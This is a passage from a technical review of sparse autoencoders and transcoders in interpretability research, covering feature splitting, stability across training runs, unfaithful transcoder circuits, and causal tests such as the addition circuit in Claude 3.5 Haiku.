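If many latents tile a small manifold, their decoder directions should be similar. In Gemma Scope, latents were closer to their nearest neighbours than random directions would be, but only some dictionaries had latents above a cosine similarity of 0.97, and those had 10 to 100 of them. In each of these pairs that the researchers examined, one latent was dead, and many of the live latents responded to single digits or single letters. The researchers wonder whether these latents had begun to tile a manifold during training before one in each close pair was turned off to reduce L0.

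This is good evidence against the fine tiling of circles and other low-dimensional curves. It is weaker evidence for manifolds with more dimensions, where even many latents can stay well apart. If 10,000 directions are spread as evenly as possible over a sphere in seven dimensions, the similarity between nearest neighbours is only about 0.88. For random directions, it is typically about 0.96, still below 0.97.

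The many close pairs in the Inception-v1 dictionary could be plain duplicates, so they don't show whether real SAEs are in the harmful regime either, and Michaud and colleagues leave that question open. Bhalla and colleagues have since found that real dictionaries do represent manifolds, such as one for years, with groups of latents in which each latent responds to one part. This is strong evidence that tiling occurs, but the harmful regime also requires the groups to keep growing and take up latents that could have represented rarer features.

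The sparsity penalty also affects whether the number of features stops growing. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes SAEs of different sizes trained on a small network that had learned to tell whether certain groups of bits contained an odd number of ones. With a penalty weight of 0.1 or more, the number of features the SAEs appeared to find levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weight of 0.01 it kept rising at every size tested, and with a weight of 10 the features disappeared. The plateau is encouraging, but bits are discrete, so the task does not test whether the number also levels off for a curved quantity.

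### New latents and refined ones

The allocation model cannot settle the matter, so it helps to look at what the extra latents in real dictionaries do. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. If it did, the latent carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and adding the latent counted it twice.

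"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" starts with GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents. It calls a latent in the larger dictionary "novel" if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at most 0.7 with that of every latent in the smaller one, and a "reconstruction" latent otherwise. The paper then adds each latent from the larger dictionary to the smaller one on its own.

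| Latents in the larger dictionary | Number | Reduced the error when added | Increased the error when added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 879 | 281 | 598 |

One of the novel latents responds to the phrase "make sure". The closest latents in the smaller dictionary respond to words like "suggest", "surely" and "protect", and none has a similarity to it above 0.36. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%.

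Adding the reconstruction latents to the smaller dictionary makes reconstruction worse, but swapping them in for its similar latents usually lowers L0 and slightly raises the error. The researchers could turn one dictionary into the next larger one in small steps by adding the novel latents and then swapping in the reconstruction latents, group by group.

A larger dictionary both adds new features and refines existing ones. For this pair, 43% of the latents in the larger dictionary were new, though Bussmann and Leask give about 35% in their summary. Neither number is very firm. They call the threshold of 0.7 for separating the two groups somewhat arbitrary, and almost a third of the latents above it still reduced the error. For two Gemma Scope dictionaries, a threshold of 0.4 worked better.

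The days of the week are an example of refinement. The dictionary of 768 latents has one latent for weekdays in general. The dictionary of 49,152 has separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and the other days, and the general latent's direction is close to the average of their directions. This fits the conjecture by Bricken and colleagues that a small dictionary returns averages of finer features.

A reader of the post had predicted a more orderly sequence. The days seem to lie around a circle in a plane, so one latent should split first into three, the fewest that can surround the centre, and then into seven. The splitting should stop there because there are only seven days. Bussmann and Leask replied that their results didn't quite match this. Besides the seven latents for single days, they found latents that respond to several days at once. A dictionary can therefore have more than seven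 latents for a quantity with only seven values.

### Large latents as combinations of small ones

Some reconstruction latents were each similar to several latents in the smaller dictionary. Splitting cannot explain this, because a latent produced by splitting should resemble the one latent it came from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Bussmann, Leask and their colleagues suggest that these latents are combinations, which a sparsity penalty encourages. For example, one latent could represent a blue square in place of separate latents for "blue" and "square".

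A meta-SAE is a second SAE trained on the decoder directions of the first. In one experiment, each direction in a GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 latents served as one training example. The meta-SAE reconstructed each direction from a dictionary of 2,304 "meta-latents", using about four at a time.

The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. To check whether such lists make sense in general, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the right latent from five. It succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size. Replacing them with the most similar ordinary latents and retraining the encoder made the reconstruction only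 slightly worse.

The paper concludes that no dictionary size gives canonical units, meaning units that are unique, complete and impossible to break down further. Small dictionaries are incomplete, because larger ones contain novel latents, and large dictionaries contain latents that break down into smaller parts. The researchers advise choosing a size to suit the task. Their own tests support this, since the best size varied across eight sets of texts when they used single latents to detect known properties.

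The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is strong, because adding the missing latents measurably improves the reconstruction. The meta-SAE evidence is weaker, because the meta-latents explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Nearly half of what distinguishes one latent from another was unexplained, and some of that could be a direction specific to Einstein. A meta-SAE is also trained to be sparse, like any other SAE, so the parts it finds need not be the parts that the model uses. The result shows that many latents in large dictionaries resemble combinations of meta-latents, but not that the model represents Einstein by combining "scientist" and "German".

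### Curvature and diminishing returns

The benefit of extra latents also differs between the layers of a model. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, studied this using all 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries for the main activation vectors of Gemma 2, which cover the 26 layers of the 2B model and the 42 layers of the 9B model. For each layer they fitted a scaling law, which at a given L0 has the form

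error = A × N^(−a) + B

N is again the number of latents. The exponent a describes how quickly the error falls as latents are added, and B is the error that would remain however many were added. Most layers had dictionaries of only two sizes, too few to estimate B, so the researchers set it to zero for the main comparison.

The exponent varied greatly with depth. About five sixths of the way through the model, it was within roughly 0.03 of the 0.181 that an earlier study found at the same relative depth in a GPT-4 model. With an exponent of 0.15, ten times as many latents reduce the error by 29%. In the middle layers, the same increase reduced the error even less.

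Zaher and colleagues then compared the exponents with the shape of the activations. They measured curvature as the average distance of the activation vectors from a flat approximation to their neighbourhood, and estimated intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways the vectors vary locally. Extra latents helped least where the activations were most curved. In the 9B model, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation in the exponent between layers, and intrinsic dimension alone accounted for 81%.

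Almost anything that changes steadily with depth would correlate with the exponent, so the fit was also tested on blocks of neighbouring layers that had been left out of it. Geometry predicted the exponents in these layers better than any smooth function of depth did.

Curvature and dimension rise and fall together in Gemma, so the researchers trained TopK dictionaries on 150 artificial manifolds in which the two varied independently. Their effects separated fairly clearly on the manifolds with at least seven dimensions. Dimension accounted for 82% of the variation in how quickly reconstruction improved as the dictionary grew, and curvature for only 9%. Curvature accounted for 51% of the variation in the error that remained at the largest dictionary size, and dimension for 23%. The SAEs reconstructed perfectly flat manifolds almost without error.

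This makes the Gemma result less direct than it looks. A high floor makes the error seem to fall at a lower rate when the fit ignores the floor. If extra latents halve the removable part of the error from 0.2 to 0.1 but a floor of 0.1 remains, the total error falls by only a third. Zaher and colleagues think curvature predicts the exponent in Gemma largely for this reason. Only six layers had enough dictionary sizes to estimate the floor itself, and among these, the more curved layers in each model had higher floors.

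Google DeepMind trained dictionaries of different sizes for different lengths of time, so the exponents describe this collection and may not hold for fully trained SAEs. The study also measured error without counting how many latents served each feature. It supports the idea that curved features use up latents while reducing error only a little, but it doesn't show that they crowd out rare features.

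### Do two training runs agree?

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights learn less similar latents as the dictionary grows. If larger dictionaries were converging on the model's own features, the latents should become more similar. The paper paired the latents of two TopK dictionaries one to one, and counted a pair as shared if the similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder directions and the decoder directions. The runs shared 42% of about 32,000 latents for Pythia-160M and 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B.

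Adding runs reduced the number of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine runs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these had clear meanings, so a single run evidently leaves out interpretable latents that another would produce. When Paulo and Belrose varied the dictionary size for the same model, larger dictionaries overlapped less.

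Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested this more widely. They called a latent stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. The table gives the share of stable latents in four of the nine combinations of model and layer they tested.

| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
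|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 34% | 36% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42% | 56% | 63% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51% | 57% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 68% | 63% | 51% |

The share of stable latents fell from the smallest dictionary to the largest in seven of the nine combinations, though by less than two percentage points in two of those seven. Part of the fall may come from training, because latents become more stable with longer training, and with a fixed amount of data each latent in a large dictionary gets fewer examples. But training does not eliminate instability. In one GPT-2 setting, about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

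The type of SAE matters at least as much as its size. On the same layer of GPT-2, 81% of latents were stable in an L1 dictionary (L0 of 62) and 52% in a TopK dictionary (L0 of 64). This helps explain why *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, which used L1 dictionaries for GPT-2, reports that 94% of latents match between dictionaries of the same size. But the L1 dictionary in the newer comparison explained only 83% of the variance, against 89% for TopK, so some of its stability may come from leaving out the parts that are hard to reconstruct.

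TopK dictionaries from different runs also have less in common when more latents are active. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for Pythia-70M, 64% of latents recurred in all three runs with 64 active latents, but only 3% did with 256. With 256, most latents were almost never active, and only about 16% of the rest recurred.

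*Position* (2025) argues that researchers should make agreement between runs a standard requirement and proposes measuring it by the average similarity of matched latents. That would be a useful check, but poor agreement does not make a description false, because two runs can divide the same circle at different places and both be right.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of something like this in real dictionaries. Their unstable latents rarely recurred individually, but as a group they occupied much the same subspace in every run, and that subspace had fewer effective dimensions than the stable latents' did. The researchers reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features pointed in general directions and another 20 lay in one plane. The 80 recurred in almost every run, while a latent for the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, even though every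 run recovered the plane.

Some unstable latents may not come from such a plane, and most seem to matter little. Unstable latents were active less than half as often as stable ones, and many responded to word fragments, such as "Tor" or "wr" at the start of a word. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to allow for this lower activity, still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing the stable ones did.

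Lim and colleagues found that closely packed latents recurred more often than isolated ones. A latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours was the best single predictor of whether it would recur. They had expected the opposite, since a crowded region leaves room for many equally good arrangements.

Such a result could be an artefact, because a latent in a crowded region might pass the threshold by matching the wrong neighbour. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, proved that two latents with identical decoder directions may never be active together, even if both dictionaries reconstruct their inputs exactly. Lim and colleagues therefore compared the activity of the matched latents. With 64 active latents, the activity of a stable latent and its match in another run typically had a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was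 highest in the most crowded regions.

The correlation between a stable latent and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary was typically 0.03 or less. Latents that cover overlapping stretches of one curve should be more strongly correlated. For the idealised pair from the Haiku example, the correlation would be about 0.24 if counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150. Most of these close neighbours therefore look more like separate kinds within a category than overlapping parts of one curve.

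## Whether the pieces reflect the model's own computation

A dictionary can rebuild a model's activation vectors accurately and still misrepresent how the model computes with them. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) traces this problem to a change in what researchers use dictionaries for.

An SAE models a representation, so its latents work like coordinates. Many sets of coordinates can describe the same point, and Olah thinks any set is valid if its latents each have one clear meaning and together account for the activations. A poor set may make the model's computation hard to follow, but it won't mislead anyone about what the activations contain.

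A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so it models a computation, and its latents stand in for the layer's neurons. Researchers can then trace how one latent drives another without approximating the nonlinear step in between. But different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, just as many sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list. A transcoder may have clear latents and a low error on ordinary text, yet work differently from the model and go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. According to Olah, this difference is limited because each transcoder replaces a single step and has to match the model's state after that step. He compares this to sorting programs that had to agree on their memory contents after every operation, which would probably be the same program.

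His verdict on SAEs is a little generous, because it holds for all the active latents together but not for each one alone. Someone who reads only the "starts with S" latent gets the wrong answer about whether "short" starts with S, even though using an SAE involves no claim about computation.

Olah sorts worries about dictionaries into two classes. Mechanistic faithfulness concerns whether the replacement uses the model's own mechanism, and simplicity concerns whether it describes that mechanism in the cleanest way. He puts feature manifolds approximated by many discrete latents under simplicity, because they make the mechanism harder to understand. He worries more about faithfulness, because people cannot reliably learn true things about the model from an unfaithful replacement. He also acknowledges that many worries belong partly to both classes. Approximating a manifold with many latents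 is purely a problem of simplicity only if the approximation is accurate, and in a transcoder the latents must also accurately approximate what the model does with the manifold.

### Two correct latents and an invented one

Olah's toy model is a one-layer network that outputs the absolute value of each coordinate of its input. Two ReLU neurons do this exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x = −0.7, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.7. A transcoder trained on this network finds the same two units for each coordinate. Both latents are correct, even though they represent one quantity, because the network handles positive and negative values separately. A single latent for "size of x" would be simpler but would hide this separation.

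In the training data, each coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. Olah then adds a special input p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …) and repeats it. When p makes up 5% of the data, the transcoder learns a new latent that adds the following to the output:

p × ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

This latent detects p and produces the whole answer for p. The ordinary latents for the first three coordinates rotate so that they stay off on p. The network itself gives p no special treatment, so the transcoder has memorized p when the model did not.

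Such a latent forms only if the transcoder's training data contains a repeated input and the training rewards sparsity. When Olah varied both, the amount of memorization depended on their product. The latent increases sparsity because it replaces three active latents with one on p. If p makes up 5% of the inputs, the average L0 falls by 0.1.

The invented latent is a composite, like the one for "the" in physics texts. Such a composite can be a harmless extra coordinate in an SAE, but in a transcoder it misrepresents which inputs affect which outputs. Suppose λ = 1 and b = 2, and the ordinary latents stay off near p. At p, the new latent has an activity of 3 − 2 = 1, and the transcoder's output is exactly right. If the first coordinate drops to 0.9, the network outputs (0.9, 1, 1) for the first three coordinates, but the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

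This difference shows up in a layer's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The network and the transcoder give the same output at p, but for the three coordinates there, the network's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the transcoder's has ones in all nine entries.

Olah therefore tried adding this difference to the transcoder's loss:

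‖J(network) − J(transcoder)‖²

The full Jacobian-matching penalty takes a lot of compute for a large model, but multiplying both Jacobians by random vectors and comparing the results gives the same penalty on average. In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the memorized latent but left the ordinary latents for the three coordinates slightly rotated.

A transcoder can artificially improve its Jacobian match by using latents that have large weights but are barely active, because these change the Jacobian while adding little to the sparsity penalty. Olah reduced this problem by using a penalty closer to a count of active latents. A perfect match may also be undesirable in a model with superposition. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, Olah expects its Jacobian to contain one strong effect and nine weak ones left over from the neurons' other roles. A transcoder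 that matched all ten effects would reproduce this interference too. He presents all of this as preliminary, and the toy model proves that unfaithful latents can occur but doesn't show how often they do.

### Many steps rewritten as one

A cross-layer transcoder reads the activations at one layer but can write to the outputs of all later layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) used this design because ordinary transcoders often have similar latents in layer after layer, which makes circuits long. One cross-layer latent can replace a chain of similar latents. The design also weakens the protection Olah described, since one latent can now cover several steps at once.

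Ameisen and colleagues asked a model to complete "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Transcoders for individual layers showed a path with seven Copenhagen latents in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder replaced with latents in layer 1. In the longer path, the Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, after which latents for the city and the country reinforce each other. If the model works this way, the cross-layer transcoder's shorter circuit leaves out part of the mechanism.

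*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) demonstrates the problem in a network with known weights. The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each 1 or −1, and determines whether both a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons, such as ReLU(a − b − 1), which equals 1 only if a is 1 and b is −1. The second layer has one neuron, which applies ReLU to the sum of those four outputs minus 1, so it equals 1 only if both pairs differ.

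The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer latents. Its eight live latents, all in the first layer, formed a lookup table. Four of the 16 possible inputs make the answer true, and each of the four had its own latent that wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. The other four latents each detected a pair that did not differ. An ordinary transcoder for each layer was just as accurate and used second-layer latents.

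This is a clear case of false splitting. The network has one neuron for "both pairs differ", while the transcoder has four latents, one for each way this can happen. The network cannot produce the answer without its second-layer neuron, and nothing in the transcoder's circuit corresponds to that neuron, even though a label for any of the four latents could be accurate.

The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut because having an active latent write to more layers adds little to the penalty. In one common form, the penalty depends on the length of the vector made by concatenating all of a latent's decoder vectors. If a latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the concatenated vector has length √4 = 2. Four separate latents, each writing a vector of length 1 to one layer, would have a total length of 4.

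The evidence from language models is weaker. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while single-layer transcoders had similar numbers at every layer. In circuits for Gemma-2-2B, almost all of a cross-layer transcoder's contribution to the output came from the first two layers.

The researchers also compared explanations of how Gemma predicts the word "sell" in a sentence from the MIT software license. Transcoders for individual layers showed two groups of latents working together, one for forms of "sell" and one for lists of present-tense verbs. Weakening the verb latents changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented license, so these latents are not specific to the memorized text. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to them, and its circuit looked like plain memorization.

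Nobody knows Gemma's true circuit, so the researchers accept that the cross-layer version might be right. They also note that a lookup table is easy with 16 inputs but may be impossible for most of what a language model does. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports a milder discrepancy. A cross-layer transcoder revealed interpretable structure in how GPT-2 compares numbers, but the structure differed somewhat from the circuit earlier researchers had found by other methods.

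Critics also had a more basic objection to the toy model, that a single layer could compute the same function. If the replacement always gives the right answer, it may not matter that it takes one step instead of two. One critic cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and asked for examples. The researchers replied that two methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every pair of numbers and still be different methods.

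The reply is right about whether the latents are the model's own parts. It is also true, as in the objection, that a user who only wants to predict outputs may lose nothing, but anyone who wants to predict the effect of removing a neuron does lose something, even on familiar inputs.

### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They used a cross-layer transcoder, so the warnings above apply, but they tested the resulting circuit in the model itself. They plotted each latent's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which shows exactly when the latent is active on this task. They had made several mistakes when they labeled latents only from ordinary text. For example, they had labeled one latent "the sum ends in 5" when it was actually for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9".

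The circuit has a precise path, which uses last digits to determine that the sum ends in 5, and an approximate path, which uses overlapping latents to estimate the sum's size. According to Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, latents for "add something near 57" feed one for "add something near 36 to something near 60", which feeds one for "the sum is near 92". Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so an estimate of 88 to 97 and a last digit of 5 together give 95.

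The researchers tested the circuit by suppressing groups of latents, which they did by reversing the sign of their activity. Suppressing the last-digit latents for either number disabled the precise path and left the approximate one mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size latents for the two numbers did the opposite. When they suppressed the latents for the final 6, Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 while keeping the tens digit. Suppressing the latents for the final 9 gave 91, but the same logic predicts 92. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

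The latent for "6 plus 9" is also active outside written sums, such as in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku has to predict the year 1995. The first volume would fall in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36. Replacing this latent with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year to 1998, which ends in 8, as the sum of 9 and 9 does. This is strong evidence that Haiku uses something very like a table of last digits, because the same intervention changes the last digit as expected in a context with no plus sign.

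The way neurons switch on is also a reason to expect separate table entries in the model itself. Haiku's neurons, like the transcoder's latents, switch on when a weighted sum of their inputs is high enough. Suppose that one unit reads both numbers directly and is on for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which both make 5. Its weighted sums for these two problems have the same total as its weighted sums for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same numbers appear in the same positions. The unit must then also be on for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, although neither makes 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step to pick out only the problems that make 5, but this argument doesn't establish which intermediate pieces it uses.

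The experiments support the division between last digits and rough size, but provide much less evidence about the divisions within rough size. The researchers changed whole groups of similar latents together, so they did not test whether Haiku represents "near 57" as a separate unit or as part of a continuous scale.

Other work suggests a continuous description. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them by rotating it, like the hands of a clock, and interventions supported this account. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes similar circular representations in Llama 3.1 8B, which works out the month six months after August by computing 8 + 6 = 14 and converting the result to February.

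Ameisen and colleagues regard the two accounts of addition as largely compatible, since rough size and last digit correspond to slow and fast turns around a circle. They also acknowledge that their latents may not be the most compact way to divide the computation, and that some periodic latents may be artifacts. But some important latents, such as one for sums that start with 95, can't be described simply in terms of circles, so in those cases the helix may be the incomplete account.

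### Readable latents from random networks

Researchers often take clear meanings as a sign that latents reflect the model's own computation. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on Pythia models whose learned weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model then wrote a description of each latent and used it to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the latent.

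In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. The scores fell to near chance only in a control where each token received a new random vector each time it appeared. A random network still passes on information about which token it received, which is apparently enough to produce many readable latents.

Latents from random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, at every depth. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties. Heap and colleagues also note that an SAE may describe a random network quite faithfully, because passing on the structure of the input is a simple form of computation. So readable latents may be accurate, but the result shows that a clear description of each member of a split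 group can come from regularities in the text and need not reflect anything the model learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomized parts of the SAE. One version froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder directions. A third let the decoder directions move, but only if they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. These constrained SAEs scored nearly as well as ordinary ones.

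| Measure | Constrained SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known properties | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts in the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row matters most here because it involves intervening on the model. Edits can evidently succeed even when the latents' directions were not free to match the model's features.

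The limit of 0.8 still allows a latent in the third version to learn a great deal. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that start, whereas two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The third version's good scores therefore do not mean that random directions are as good as learned ones.

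Artificial data allowed a more direct test because the true features were known. Korznikov and colleagues combined 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with some much more frequent than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. When all the features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9%, so the failure is not inevitable.

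### What would show that a division is real

Better evidence would come from each latent's causes and effects within the model. If two latents in a group are separate parts of the model's computation, they should have different causes earlier in the model, different later components should use them, and changing one should have effects that changing the other does not. Shi and colleagues likewise rank claims about a feature, from the claim that it is present in the activations up to an explanation of the computation, and the higher claims require interventions.

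Ameisen and colleagues' addition experiments are a good causal test. Suppressing the last-digit inputs affected one path but not the other, as one would expect of separate parts. In another of their examples, the divisions between three latents play no role. The model has to complete the acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", and the three latents respond to "Digital" in different contexts and with different capitalization. All three promote the same later latents, because all that matters on that prompt is that the word starts with D.

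A circuit diagram alone is not enough for such a test, since its connections belong to the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues deleted latents, compared the effects on later latents with the strengths in their diagrams, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They caution that their way of intervening almost guarantees that a latent's direct effect on the next one will appear. The informative comparison is for effects further along.

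Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives the best example of similar latents being used by different parts of a model. When Claude models answer a question about the color of grass, two of the active latents look nearly identical. Both respond to the word "green", mostly in passages of code, and both make "green" tokens more likely. Yet suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

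Connections to later latents explain the difference between the two "green" latents. The first feeds latents for naming colors, including one that promotes the word "green". The second feeds latents for writing colors as hexadecimal codes. The researchers therefore asked the model for the hex value of green. Suppressing the second latent changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. Merging the two latents into one "green" unit would lose a distinction that the model uses.

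To rank the connections, the researchers multiplied the fixed weight V between an earlier latent s and a later latent t by a measure of how often they are active together:

V × average(aₛ × aₜ) / average(aₜ)

Here a is a latent's activity. The adjustment is necessary because many pairs of latents have large weights between them but are never active on the same text, so those weights have no effect in practice.

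The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one changed the model's behavior on a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates using different information. A score of 0 means Claude always ranked the right latent first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each latent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Passages that activate it most | 0.457 |
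| Passages and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Passages and later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing, and the connections helped only modestly. Ten groups are too few for a precise estimate. They were also chosen because their latents looked alike but had different effects, so they can't show how often similar latents have different roles.

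### When interventions give the wrong impression

When changing a single latent has no effect, the result is hard to interpret. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that deleting one latent rarely changed a behavior that the researchers knew it was tied to. The paper attributes this to splitting and redundancy, because other latents in the group can still carry the information. The researchers instead added each latent's direction to the activations. This works even if several latents carry the same information, so it is useful for finding a latent's role but can't show that the latent is separate from the rest of its group.

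A latent's effects also depend on the context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent in many contexts and recorded how the model's next-token scores changed each time. They used three types of SAE for Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 latents. To avoid counting reconstruction errors, they compared the full SAE reconstruction with the same reconstruction minus one latent.

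Only a few latents had effects that pointed in one consistent direction. Latents tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects with some structure, but usually along several directions. Latents tied to operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, mostly had scattered effects, which makes sense if the word to copy is different each time.

Two latents can have different effects on one prompt and still play the same role. To show that their roles differ, a test would have to find that the two latents' effects differ more from each other than each latent's own effects vary between contexts.

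Summary measures can mislead here as well. Suvorikova and colleagues define the causal similarity of two latents by comparing the output changes that follow from removing each one, over many inputs. If the rest of the model acts as a fixed linear map, they prove that

causal similarity = co-activation × similarity of output directions

where co-activation measures how far the two latents are active on the same inputs. Suppose that an SAE splits one latent into four equal pieces that have the same decoder direction but are never active together. All four push the output in the same direction, so the division could be entirely arbitrary. But their co-activation is zero, and so is their causal similarity. A low score would then reflect the way the SAE divides up the inputs and not any difference in what the model does with the pieces. To test the division, researchers would have to look at the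 similarity of output directions separately.

Activation patterns cannot replace these interventions. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows that scores based on activity and scores based on interventions measure different things, and that in four combinations of model and SAE, a researcher would choose different latents depending on which type of score they used.

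Continuous quantities need a further control. Two latents for neighboring stretches of a curve will have different effects simply because they stand for different values. This would still be true if every boundary moved by half a stretch, so different effects cannot show that the boundaries match divisions in the model's own computation. One could compare the original latents with a set shifted this way. If the original set predicted the model's behavior better, or if later components changed their response at the original boundaries, that would be some evidence that the model uses these divisions. The existing interventions on the character count act on the curve as a whole, so they do not test this.

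### The group and its members

The case for split latents as a true description of the model's computation rests mainly on groups of latents. Ten latents can together follow a curve that Haiku uses, and a set of rough-size latents can together represent the magnitude of a sum. On this view, the exact boundaries between latents matter no more than the choice of units in a measurement. Some boundaries do follow the model's own distinctions, as with the "green" latents, even where the latents look redundant to a reader.

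The opposing argument is that researchers rarely interpret latents only as a group. They draw circuits in which each latent has its own causes and effects, which assumes that the model's computation is divided in the same way as the latents. But optimizing a transcoder for sparsity can create divisions that the model doesn't have, as the memorized input and the lookup table showed.

Ameisen and colleagues found a likely example in Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found latents that were active on some of the prompts, but none that was active on all twelve. The latents were less general in larger transcoders. Haiku may have several separate mechanisms for producing "during", but it is hard to see why their number should depend on the size of the transcoder.

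They also measured how well the transcoder predicts the effects of small changes to the model's activations. One layer later, the predicted and actual effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the errors grew over further layers. The largest transcoders reconstructed the activations better than smaller ones but predicted these effects slightly worse. At least by this measure, the finer pieces in larger transcoders did not describe the model's mechanism more accurately.

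The two positions are compatible if one is about the group and the other about its members. For the character count and the size of a sum, the evidence supports both positions. The group describes something the model uses, and the exact boundaries between its members probably come from the dictionary. In the toy circuit with four latents for one neuron, even the group leaves out a step. For categories, the answer can depend on the task. The three "digital" latents act as one unit when the task requires the letter D, but each could have a different role in a prompt that depends on capitalization.

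## Measuring the fragmentation and regrouping the pieces

To interpret split latents as a group, a reader has to know which latents belong together, but the SAE's dictionary doesn't show this because it is just a list. Bhalla and colleagues tried to measure how widely SAEs scatter curved features across their latents, and then to find the groups without knowing the quantities in advance.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

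They distinguish three ways in which latents can cover a feature manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the flat space containing the manifold, and the same latents are active everywhere on the manifold. The group has at most one latent per dimension of that space, so a circle gets two and a helix three. The latents work like coordinate axes. This definition is a little too strict for a real SAE, which needs at least three latents for a circle.

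In shattering, each latent is active on its own stretch of the manifold, and few are active at once. As you move along the curve, one latent turns off and the next turns on. The number of latents depends on the size of the manifold, not on the number of dimensions in the space that contains it.

In dilution, several latents are active at each point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. Many latents partly repeat each other, and the group often has about ten times as many latents as there are dimensions.

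All three can occur with low reconstruction error. Bhalla and colleagues consider dilution the hardest to interpret, because the latents are neither axes nor places.

### Forty-eight known shapes

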